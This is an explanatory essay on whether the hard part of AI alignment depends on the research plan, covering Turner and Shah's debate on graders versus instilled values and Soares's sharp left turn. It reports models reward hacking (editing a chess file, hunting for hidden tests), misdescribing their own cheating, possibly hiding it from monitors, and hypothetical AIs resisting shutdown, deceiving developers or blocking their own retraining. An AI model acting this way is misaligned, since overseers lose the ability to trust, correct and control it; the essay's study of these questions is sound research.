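# Does the hard part of AI alignment depend on the research plan?

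## What researchers mean by the hard part of alignment

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, even when the system is very capable. Researchers often say that a piece of work misses "the hard part" of alignment. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL*, makes that complaint about most technical safety work. Researchers disagree about which part is hard, although the phrase suggests a single difficulty that a competent person could identify. They also propose very different ways of reaching aligned AI, which raises the question of whether a given part is hard because of the problem itself or because of the approach a researcher takes.

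### Training, and two ways it can go wrong

Developers build a modern AI system as a network of simple processing units that learns from examples, rather than writing out its behaviour as a list of rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how training algorithms adjust the strengths of the connections between units when the model makes mistakes. A number called the loss measures how bad a mistake was, and training pushes it down. In reinforcement learning, training pushes up a number called the reward. Developers give positive feedback for the outputs they want and negative feedback for the ones they don't. This feedback can come from people's judgments of the outputs or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

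*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective, which is what developers care about, and the proxy they use in its place. One example is a self-driving car. Its developers want it to drive safely and comfortably, but they cannot write that as a formula, so they train a model to predict what human drivers do. On a wide road, a human may drift a little to the left or right, and a model that predicts this drift slightly better has a lower loss throughout ordinary driving. A model that assigns a 50% probability to hitting a rare obstacle has only a slightly higher average loss, because the obstacle is rare. The more dangerous of two models can therefore have the lower average loss.

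This is a failure of *outer alignment*, the problem of finding a training objective that would be good if the system optimized it. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. These are separate problems because the loss function that developers use in training is distinct from the objective that a model learns to follow internally, as the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of an experiment in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent developed the goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests. An agent with such a goal can perform well during training but may not do so in a new situation.

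The line between outer and inner alignment is less firm than these definitions suggest. Suppose a detector learns to recognize cows from photographs taken in grassy fields, then fails on a cow standing on sand. Many people would call this an inner alignment failure, since the system learned the wrong thing from a sensible objective. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count the choice of training data as part of the proxy, so on their account the proxy itself was faulty, which makes this an outer alignment failure. The detector fails in the same way under either label, but the label affects whether researchers try to improve the data and objectives or to better control what a network learns from them.

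### Plans, subproblems and bottlenecks

A *research plan* is a proposed way to achieve aligned AI. It has an intended result, assumptions about the systems involved, and *subproblems*, the parts somebody must solve for the plan to work. The *bottleneck* is the unsolved subproblem that most limits the plan's progress.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described the overall structure in another interview on AXRP (2021) as "an or of ands". Any one of several approaches might be enough, but each has a list of things that all have to go right. Some of these requirements are specific to one approach, while others are shared by many. Christiano's example of a shared requirement is some version of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

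Christiano put outer and inner alignment on some of the lists but not others. They fit what Christiano called a two-step plan, in which researchers first develop an objective that captures what humans want and then build a system that has internalized it. Christiano thought the split did not clearly apply to many other approaches. A year earlier, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, had judged all eleven plans under the same four headings: outer alignment, inner alignment, competitiveness in training cost, and competitiveness in performance. Using the same headings makes plans easy to compare, but it assumes that every plan has an outer part and an inner part. A reader could therefore come away thinking that the two problems are unavoidable, when they result from the choice of headings.

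### An example with invented costs

Suppose that the field has three plans, and that somebody could measure how many years a good team would need to solve each subproblem. Nobody can do this for real alignment problems, and real subproblems overlap, so their years can't simply be added. The numbers are only meant to make the logic clear.

All three plans need subproblem A. Plan 1 also needs B, plan 2 also needs C and D, and plan 3 also needs E.

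| Plan | Needs, besides A | Hardest part if A costs 2 | Total cost | Hardest part if A costs 12 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (9) | B | 11 | A | 21 |
| 2 | C (5) and D (3) | C | 10 | A | 20 |
| 3 | E (6) | E | 8 | A | 18 |

With A at 2, three researchers who each work on a different plan will name three different hard parts, and all three will be right. Their plans share only A, which is the easiest item on every list.

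If the difficulty of A rises to 12 and nothing else changes, all three researchers name A as the hard part. Because their plans are quite different, an outsider could reasonably conclude that A is the hard part of alignment under any plan.

Then somebody proposes a plan 4, which requires solving only F and takes 7 years. A would still take 12 years to solve, but it is no longer necessary, and the shortest route to aligned AI falls from 18 years to 7. The three researchers agreed on A because all their plans happened to include it. A's difficulty still matters, because it affects how much time plan 4 saves. Plan 4 is eleven years shorter than plan 3, but if A took only 2 years, the difference would be a single year and hardly anyone would bother to look for plan 4.

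### What "it depends on the plan" can mean

The claim that the hard part of alignment depends on the research plan could mean any of three things, and different evidence would count against each.

One claim is that some subproblems have to be solved under some research plans but not others. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner makes this kind of claim about *robust grading*, which means scoring an AI system's plans so reliably that no bad plan gets a high score, even when a capable system searches for one. Turner thinks robust grading is extremely hard, perhaps harder than alignment as a whole, but unnecessary, because only one style of research plan requires it. To refute this kind of claim, a critic has to show that the alternative research plan fails or that it also requires solving the subproblem.

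Another claim is that the plan determines how well a subproblem has to be solved. Suppose solving A in full takes 12 units of effort and a rough version takes 4. If the rough version is enough for plan 3, the plan's total drops from 18 to 10 and its hardest part is E again, although A is still on the list. Two people can then disagree about how hard A is because one has the full version in mind and the other the rough one. Christiano uses both standards when he describes the two-step plan. He says the objective should capture what humans want "well enough to be getting on with", and ideally would capture it exactly.

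The hard part of alignment as a whole also depends on what counts as solving it. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw out their main beneficial capabilities, and have avoided a loss of control over AI. Carlsmith sets aside several stricter standards. One would require a method for safely building the most powerful AI that is physically possible. Another would require that a careful developer be able to stay safe while keeping pace with an extremely reckless one, and a third would require security against loss of control forever. A researcher who holds a plan to one of these standards will find hard problems in it that Carlsmith's definition does not require solving, or at least does not require human researchers to solve without AI help. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's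 framework makes the choice of standard explicit by giving every requirement a threshold for acceptable loss. If the loss function and data stay the same, loosening the threshold can only make the requirement easier to meet.

The weakest claim is that the plan determines which remaining subproblem is the largest. The table shows this when A has a difficulty of 2. All three plans need the same version of A, and it is equally hard in each, so the plans differ only in their other subproblems. The claim is true whenever two plans have different largest subproblems, which must be common, and it can be true even if there is some difficulty that every plan faces.

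The word "left" matters too, because the answer changes as work gets done. If a team solves B, the largest remaining part of plan 1 is A, which has size 2. New evidence can change the answer too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger recalled estimating at the start of 2024 that there was a 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophic misalignment arising from pre-training alone, the first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. By late 2025 the estimate was 1 to 5 per cent. Hubinger's largest worry in 2024 had been long training on tasks that reward influence over the world, at 20 to 25 per cent, and it was still the largest in late 2025 because developers had done little training of that kind. Hubinger also thought the hard part of outer alignment was overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and that the models of that time did not yet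 pose this difficulty because people could still check their work directly.

These claims are easy to confuse, and confusing them can prolong an argument about the hard part. Researchers can face different bottlenecks even when their plans share a difficulty. All three plans in the table share A, for example, even when it is nobody's bottleneck. And as plan 4 shows, a bottleneck may be avoidable even if every plan so far has had it.

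### Three positions, and why the difference matters

Researchers have taken roughly three positions on where the difficulty lies. The first is that the difficulties depend on the plan, so what looks like the hard part of alignment may be a problem that one approach creates. The second is that every workable plan meets the same central difficulty. This view underlies the charge by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that most existing plans miss the hard bits. The third is that researchers find the hard parts by comparing many plans and looking for subproblems that limit progress on many of them, which John Wentworth calls robust bottlenecks in *The Plan* (2023).

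The choice between them affects people deciding what to work on. A student might ask two senior researchers what the hard part of alignment is. One might answer that it is getting a complete and exact account of human values into a machine, and the other that it is building a machine that lets people correct it or switch it off even though resisting would serve its goals. The student may well conclude that one researcher is confused or is promoting a favourite project.

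Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and among the most pessimistic people in the field, describes two plans for which the hard part differs. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes in earlier notes, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024), Yudkowsky says one approach is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and that nobody will ever need to stop. The other is to build an AI that doesn't want exactly that but stays open to correction. He calls the two approaches "unsolvable for two different sets of reasons" and warns that people who blur them can confuse themselves about whether alignment is necessarily difficult. The first approach requires getting the AI's values exactly right, because nobody can fix them later. The second allows the values to be somewhat wrong, so the main difficulty is keeping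 the AI correctable.

So the student should ask each researcher which plan they have in mind, how well the subproblem must be solved for that plan to work, and which parts of the plan they assume are already solved. Sometimes the disagreement will then disappear. But the two may share a plan and disagree about whether A's difficulty is 2 or 12, or one may believe in plan 4 while the other thinks F cannot be done without solving A along the way. Those are disagreements about alignment itself, so the student has a reason to find out who is right.

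## The view that difficulties come with the plan

Alex Turner argued in several 2022 essays that one real subproblem is like A in the invented example, which plan 4 made unnecessary to solve. The subproblem is to find an objective that a very capable system could safely optimize. Researchers had looked for one for years and had not found one even for simple tasks. Turner thought they needed one only because of the kind of system they planned to build. If he is right, much of what looked like the hard part of alignment comes from one family of plans.

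### The plan Turner attacks

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* describes the plan in three steps. Developers write an objective that captures what they want to a very high degree, use it to train the AI, and then get the AI to care only about optimizing that objective. Turner based this description on Christiano's account of the two-step plan, and thought that most alignment plans of the time contained many or all of these elements.

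After reading a draft, Christiano asked for a slightly weaker requirement. In the situations the system can reach, he said, the reward only has to track an action's true value closely enough that the system can't predict where the two differ. This is still demanding, because a very capable system would be good at predicting such differences.

Turner objects to all three steps. The first requires robust grading, which he thinks nobody will achieve. The second assumes that whatever developers train with must also describe the goal. The third requires a mind with a single goal, and Turner points out that nobody has observed a system perfectly aligned to its training objective. Most of the later argument has been about the first step.

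### Why a system that seeks high scores looks for errors

Turner's usual example is an AI meant to make as many diamonds as possible. The developers can't list the good plans in advance, so they have an *actor* propose plans and a *grader* estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce. The grader could be a formula, a trained model, or a prediction of what a very intelligent person would conclude after studying the plan. Outer alignment then means finding a good enough grader, and inner alignment means training the actor to propose plans that the grader scores highly.

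Suppose inner alignment succeeds completely, so the actor's only goal is a high score. It will make diamonds if that is the best way to get one, but there may be better ways. If the grader is a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years, some sequence of actions will impair their thinking so that they report an enormous number. If the grader counts the diamond crystals that will exist in 100 years, the actor can make a great many exist briefly at that moment. If the grader relies on a learned concept of a diamond, some object that isn't a diamond will probably trigger the concept more strongly than any real diamond does. A more capable actor is more likely to find plans like these. The research plan therefore needs robust grading, because the developers are safe only if the grader is right about every plan the actor can think of.

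Part of the problem is statistical. Anyone who scores several options with some error and picks the highest score tends to pick an option whose score is too high, an effect known as the *optimizer's curse*. If all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, the winning plan's score will be too high by about 0.85σ on average with 3 plans, 3.2σ with 1,000, and 4.9σ with a million, so the overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans. If the plans' true values also vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, however many plans there are.

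So a wide search does little harm when the errors are this mild. Turner's argument requires both a few plans with hugely wrong scores, such as a plan containing an argument so persuasive that the grader returns the largest number it can, and an actor that deliberately searches for such plans. Turner was 95% confident that any objective of this kind would have such errors, because the number of possible plans is exponentially large, the actor is superintelligent, and real-world judgments have no clear-cut answers. He was about 90% confident that developers would fail to secure a grader even if they made it somewhat smarter than the actor.

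### The alternative: instil the value itself

Turner concluded that the obstacle comes from this way of designing agents, and that alignment doesn't require overcoming it. In his main essay, he offers part of this as a tentative conjecture, suggesting that the familiar worries about systems finding loopholes in their objectives come from assuming that an agent must be trying to maximize the output of some evaluation.

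People evaluate plans without making a high evaluation their goal. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has graded five plans, but the goal was to have fun, and a high grade was only a sign of it. Turner imagines two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One values working hard, and the other values doing whatever the mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first. Then the second child notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her overrate any plan that involves the gym, so he starts spending less time on his work and more near the teacher. As he gets smarter, he finds larger errors in her ratings to exploit, while the first child has no reason to look for them.

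Turner therefore proposes giving the AI a direct value for diamonds, which changes what reward is for. In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws, but rewarding them helps to get the dog to stand.

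To train an AI that values diamonds, Turner suggests taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it when it collects a diamond. A clever system could easily fool this reward, but Turner thinks that may not matter if the system comes to value diamonds early in training. By the time it could fool the reward, it would see that doing so produces no diamonds. He adds that rewards late in training may have no effect, since a superintelligent system could secretly set its own learning rate to zero to avoid being changed. This suggests working mainly on the early and middle parts of training, when people can still supervise the system fairly well.

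Turner's main evidence that values can form this way comes from humans. The brain has reward circuitry, but people don't generally live to maximize its output. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends is not doing so. Nor would it be good for people to maximize it. Turner cites a medical case from the 1980s in which a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve pain stimulated herself for whole days and neglected her family and her health. Turner guesses that the human case provides "around a bit or so" of evidence against the plan he attacks, which would double the odds against it. That seems reasonable. The human case shows that values can form without a robust grader, but it is much weaker evidence that developers could choose which values form.

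Turner does not think the alternative is easy either. He says the bottleneck is predicting and controlling how an AI generalizes, especially knowing which rewards produce which values. One reader who reviewed the essay agreed that reward works like a chisel but drew the opposite conclusion, that alignment is harder because developers have even less control over the result than they thought. In terms of the invented example, Turner has proposed a plan that replaces A with F, and nobody yet knows how long F would take.

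### What repeated failure is evidence of

By 2022 researchers had failed to find a robust objective for human values, for making diamonds, or even for duplicating a single strawberry and then doing nothing else. Human values are complicated, but if the complexity of the goal were the problem, the strawberry should have been much easier. Turner infers that grading adds a large difficulty that is the same whatever the goal is.

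He then asks whether the failures are evidence that alignment as a whole is hard. They are some evidence, because if alignment were easy, somebody might have found a good objective by now. They are also evidence that looking for such an objective is the wrong approach. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, that the approach is equally likely to be good or bad, and that these are independent. Suppose also that researchers would fail 30% of the time if alignment is easy and the approach is good, and 90% of the time in the other three cases. After they fail, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 60%, and so does the probability that the approach is bad. But for someone who is already sure that the approach is bad, the probability that alignment is hard stays at 50%, because researchers using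 a bad approach would fail 90% of the time whether alignment is hard or easy. Turner's point is that once he had rejected the approach, its failures were not evidence about how hard the rest of alignment was.

The size of the effect depends on how hard people tried. One reader objected that very few researchers had worked on the problem during those years, compared with almost any easier field. If failure was 80% likely even in the favourable case, the probability that the approach is bad rises only from 50% to about 51%. This objection weakens the strawberry comparison less, because that comparison concerns how difficulty varies between goals and depends less on total effort.

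### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had given Turner feedback on the main essay, accepted the argument about graders but rejected the conclusion that developers should avoid them.

Shah notes that any AI useful for difficult tasks, however it thinks, must carry out very strongly selected plans, since ordinary plans wouldn't accomplish much. Alignment means making sure that this selection favours good outcomes. In nearly all the proposals that Shah thinks could help, information about what is good comes from people and somehow influences what the AI's plans are selected for. That includes Turner's proposal. The first child values hard work because the mother somehow instilled that value.

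If this transfer of information goes wrong, the system selects its plans for something slightly different from what people wanted. With strong enough selection, even a slight difference can lead to a very bad outcome. A system that seeks high scores may trick the grader, while a system with instilled values may have values that are slightly wrong. Shah imagines a mother who wanted a child who values hard work but got one who values doing challenging things. He signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

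Shah objects that Turner examined the first risk in detail and hardly looked at the second. An argument for preferring one design has to compare the two risks. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, similarly objected that the conflict between the programmer and the AI seems to disappear only if one forgets about the programmer. The AI pursues diamonds as it understands them, which may not be how the programmer understands them. It may then find what it regards as a brilliant new way to make diamonds, which the programmer will regard as a loophole.

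Shah also doubted that the choice would change much in practice. Even if developers should aim for direct values, he would still want research on interpretability and on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. His reason was that these methods help people notice when training has instilled the wrong thing. Turner found it hard to believe that researchers could abandon their whole picture of how agents are motivated and still have the right research priorities.

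### Whether wanting to avoid errors is enough

Turner replied that the two systems treat error in opposite ways. A system that values diamonds may stumble on a plan that fools it, but it has a reason to avoid such plans, since being fooled means fewer diamonds. If it can reflect on its own thinking, it will avoid lines of thought that seem likely to mislead it. The system that seeks high scores looks for plans that fool the grader. Turner added that values don't have to be perfect. A liking for candy consists of many small habits, and someone who lost one of them would still like candy.

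Shah agreed that a missing habit would do little harm, but he worried that the AI might learn to value the wrong thing. If developers reward it during training for producing pictures that they mistake for real diamonds, it may come to value pictures of diamonds. Or if they reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" when the rocks are in fact diamonds, it might later, with much more power, fill the universe with clear quartz.

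Shah asked whose standard defines the errors an AI avoids. Suppose an AI that values diamonds discovers a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and it may need to protect its concept of a diamond from its own search for efficiency, much as developers have to protect a grader. A careful AI will avoid errors by its own standard. If that standard differs from the developers', its care doesn't help them, and it will search for outcomes that rate highly on its own values, including outcomes that people would hate.

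Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position in a long exchange with Shah, argued that a score-seeking design adds a second problem. Under either design, developers have to instil the motivation they intended. With a score-seeking system, they also need a grader that the system can't exploit, because even if training goes exactly as intended, the system is still motivated to manipulate the grader.

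Shah accepted the count of problems but thought both came from a deeper one, which is that it is hard to judge a system's plans accurately. Developers who misjudge plans during training will reward the wrong ones and instil the wrong values, so they need to judge plans accurately to instil the right values. If they can do that, they already have a robust grader, which solves the second problem too. Shah called this argument loose and said it might fail because an 80% solution to the deeper problem might be enough to instil good values, while a score-seeking system might need a solution that is better than 99%.

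Much of the disagreement is about that gap. Turner's argument succeeds as an objection to the plan it describes. Developers would have to grade every plan a superintelligence could devise only if the superintelligence were trying to maximize the grade, and Shah's reply doesn't show otherwise. The reply does show that developers still have to judge plans well enough during training, and that Turner hasn't shown how well that is. Turner claims that his plan doesn't need robust grading at all, which is a strong claim in the previous section's terms. The exchange supports the weaker claim that his plan may need a less demanding form of robust grading.

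A diamond-valuing system needs good rewards only during training, but a score-seeking system needs a grader that keeps up with it for as long as it runs. Shah didn't think this settled the matter, because a system's values might also change for the worse as it got smarter. He pointed out that many people wouldn't be careful enough to avoid destroying themselves if they could edit their own brains.

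Foster and Shah ended with fairly similar views. Foster still thought direct values were more promising on balance, but agreed that this wasn't obvious. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would currently use a grader for tasks where people don't yet know what they want the AI to want, such as helping them work out what to value.

### Whether trained models exploit their graders

Turner and Shah had to argue mostly from thought experiments. Since then, developers have trained language models heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and the models often exploit the checks. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task.

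TIME reported an early example in February 2025. Palisade Research had asked seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, in a losing position, wrote that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces. DeepSeek R1 also tried to hack the game unprompted, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers nudged them. The researchers thought reinforcement learning might explain the difference, since o1-preview and R1 were among the first language models trained with it on a large scale.

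Turner and Shah both assume that capable systems find the errors in imperfect graders, and results like this support that assumption. Deciding between their views requires knowing why the models do this. The models may be trying to get a high score, as in the design Turner warns against, or they may have learned bad habits from faulty rewards, the problem Shah expects with Turner's alternative.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard, unseen problems in an environment secured so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then inspected the version-control system's underlying database, then searched the file system for newer code or hidden tests. Gui thinks they learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answers. If so, reward worked much as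 Turner says, by strengthening whatever had led to it. But the outcome is the one Shah described with the pictures of diamonds, because developers rewarded the wrong thing without noticing and the models kept doing it where it no longer worked.

Other evidence looks more like score-seeking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that AI agents explicitly reason about fooling the grader, sometimes after being told not to. This counts against Turner's prediction, which he shared with Shah in 2022, that developers would not end up with agents that optimize for a grader. It isn't conclusive, because a model can think about its grader on some tasks without caring only about its score. The report also cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, which Thaman took to suggest that models often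 present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models about their own cheating, the models didn't consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said the cheating was allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. A model that has a slightly wrong idea of what counts as doing the task resembles the child in Shah's example, who almost values the right thing.

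Researchers also disagree about whether reward hacking depends on how developers train a model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on gridworlds, simple game-like environments with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Leading models scored well on the reward and badly on the hidden measure, without any training on those tasks. The study concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of having capable models optimize proxies, not of particular training choices. This counts against the hope that better training alone will remove the problem. But models with no training on a gridworld may still have learned to reward hack elsewhere, as Gui thinks coding models did. And since the models had a proxy to optimize, the result is weak evidence about a system that directly values the intended outcome.

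The large differences between models suggest the opposite. The security company Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. CheatBench, a separate test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives higher rates but a similarly wide range. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports CheatBench rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

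Capability alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large, since the model with the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test is also among the most capable. AISI reached a similar view after every leading model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, according to AISI, training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. The style of cheating also varied by developer. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet for answers, while Anthropic's Claude models got around the restrictions of their test environment.

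This supports the general view that difficulties come with the plan, at least for the amount of reward hacking in current models, but it gives less support to Turner's version. The developers of these models all use graders in training, so they differ in how they carry out broadly similar plans. The rates also don't show how the best developers lowered them. Those developers may have fixed the errors in their graders, which would fit Shah's view that accurate judgment is the underlying problem, or found rewards that instil better habits despite the errors, which would fit Turner's.

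Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, raised a third possibility when he told IT Brew that training might inadvertently teach models to hide their cheating from monitors. A low measured rate of cheating could then partly reflect better concealment.

Even a low rate of cheating can add up. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that the target should be very close to 0%, because agents have many chances to cheat in a day's work. If an agent has a 0.8% probability of cheating at each chance, and the chances are independent, it has about a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances. The tests also count only cheating that the testers can recognize. Robust grading is about plans that would fool the best judge available, and a low rate of recognizable cheating is very weak evidence about how common such plans are.

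## The view that every plan meets the same difficulty

Turner thought that one family of plans had created its own obstacle. In the same year, Nate Soares argued that nearly all the plans in the field left the same problem unsolved. Cole Wyeth made a similar argument in 2026 about a slightly different difficulty. If either of them is right, the search for something like plan 4 in the invented example will probably fail, because any new plan will also need A.

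### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that some developer will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond its training. He expects it to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, probably without being trained for its most impressive feats. Humans similarly reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this point the *sharp left turn*, and he expects the system's alignment to fail at the same moment. He has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees don't, which needn't involve an AI rewriting itself.

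His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and hunger and sexual desire evolved because they served that end well enough. Those ancestors couldn't reason about genetic fitness. Modern humans can, but they still don't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Human abilities kept working in the modern world, but human desires largely stopped serving genetic fitness.

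Soares expects the same of AI. He thinks many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies all of them, and a system that starts to learn these lessons tends to keep learning them. But a system can use accurate thinking to pursue almost any goal, and nothing comparable leads it to adopt the one its developers wanted. A capable system also has reasons to stay in operation whatever its goal is. If its developers have trained it to accept being shut down, that habit will conflict with its own reasoning, and Soares expects the system to follow its reasoning.

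Steven Byrnes explains the first half of this in more detail in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He says that progress in knowledge requires producing ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper can do all three, so they come out knowing more mathematics even though nobody gave them new data. Humans used the same abilities to invent birth control, ice cream and video games, and so put themselves in situations that their drives had not evolved to handle. Their methods of finding things out still worked there because they could check their ideas against the world, but nothing similar corrected their drives.

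Soares illustrates the danger with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many games and simulated environments. The AI pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral questions correctly. The developers decide that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, some of the training still works. The AI still avoids persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, because that is part of thinking accurately. But it no longer accepts being shut down, and it will deceive the developers if that helps.

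Good behaviour before the sharp left turn is very weak evidence against Soares's view, since he expects it. He admits that this is inconvenient. He says he could change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence much better, or if AI passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. But he doesn't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them, so it is hard to test his view against later progress in AI.

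The argument therefore relies heavily on the comparison with evolution, which critics have attacked in two ways. Quintin Pope, whose argument Byrnes reviews, says that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass on far more of what they learn. Language models already take in human knowledge on a large scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump from them. Byrnes replies that passing on ideas is only part of the process, and that an AI able to judge ideas and build on them could go far beyond what people know. The second criticism is that natural selection did not train people's goals directly. It shaped the brain's reward circuitry and ways of learning, which then produced each person's goals during their lifetime. On this view, it would be better to compare how AI acquires values with how people do. Byrnes also thinks evolution is a poor analogy, although he remains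 mostly pessimistic. He attributes part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much future AI will learn on its own and how closely people will supervise it.

A recent experiment gives Soares limited support. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to make a model more aligned by training it on suitable documents. The training made a difference on tests that resembled the documents. But on more realistic tests, in which the model held conversations or acted as an agent, it scored about the same whether the documents had been chosen to make it aligned or misaligned. So alignment training can be as shallow as Soares fears. However, the effect of the harmful training faded too, and the experiment didn't involve a leap in capability. OpenAI presents these as early results for one method and hopes other versions will work better.

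### One test for many plans

A month later, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares asked whether each of about a dozen proposals, if it succeeded, would help to keep an AI aligned through the sharp left turn or to align it afterwards. He wrote most of the piece as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them.

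One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. Soares replied that this assumes the hardest step has already been solved. Developers would have to make the system truthful and keep it truthful through the turn, and he saw no reason why truthfulness should survive better than any other property. One of the researchers behind the proposal answered that they had never claimed to have solved this, and that they expected the hard parts of making AI truthful to be similar to the hard parts of making it aligned. That reply supports Soares's larger claim, because it came from someone who had a different plan and expected much the same difficulty.

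Another proposal was *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, which means getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the reports directly. In the version Soares discusses, developers train a second system alongside the AI to reveal what the AI knows, so that they can catch deceptive thoughts early and train them away. Soares objects that the AI's new abilities may not come from the training that developers control, just as most human technology accumulated in culture and not in genes, so further training may not fix the problem quickly. He adds that the AI may invent concepts that the second system can't interpret. If the second system becomes much more capable to keep up, developers have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

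Soares treats Eric Drexler's proposal differently. Drexler suggested dividing the work among narrow AI services, none of which would pursue long-term goals in the world. Soares calls this an attempt to avoid the problem, and he expects that either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will become general enough to need aligning.

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passes the test. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so researchers could learn to find familiar concepts even inside an alien mind. Soares doubts this is true in the way the plan needs, but if it were, it would solve a large part of the problem. Interpretability passes only in a very ambitious form, in which the tools still work after the turn, the AI happens to have a design that people can redirect, and people learn enough from the tools to redirect it. By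 Soares's count, four or five approaches attacked some part of the difficulty, and nine or more assumed it away or tried to avoid it.

The test therefore measures what a plan would achieve if it worked, however likely it is to work. Soares says that solving the sharp left turn is necessary but not sufficient, and he encourages work on other real problems. In the invented example, this means A is on every list, along with other things.

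Soares thinks A is only about as hard as mastering other scientific fields has been, though perhaps somewhat trickier because people may have to master it before they get much experience with very capable systems. He was pessimistic because so few people were working on it, and he summed up his prediction as "death by problem not assailed". His complaint that a plan misses the hard bits is partly about how the field divides its effort.

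Failing this test counts against a plan only if Soares is right to predict a sharp left turn. Several of the researchers he criticized did not expect one, and Christiano objected that Soares had not described the difficulty concretely enough to guide research.

### Diamonds and strawberries

Soares supports his judgments by comparing two imaginary tasks. The first, which comes from Yudkowsky, is to have an AI put two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level on a plate, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires a very capable AI. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, it either has *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, or understands very well what people mean by "doing nothing".

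The second task is to have an AI turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The outcome would be terrible, but the task tests only whether developers can give a very capable system a goal of their choosing. Soares considers it the easier of the two because the AI doesn't have to be corrigible and diamond is a simple concept, carbon atoms bonded in a regular pattern. Truth is a much harder concept because it involves what the AI communicates, what its operators believe, and which ways of explaining something count as manipulation.

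So anyone who could build the strawberry AI, or a reliably truthful one, should be able to build the diamond AI. Soares thinks nobody has any idea how to build the diamond AI, because it would do something else after the sharp left turn. He concludes that a plan for one of the harder tasks must assume a solution to the part it shares with the diamond task.

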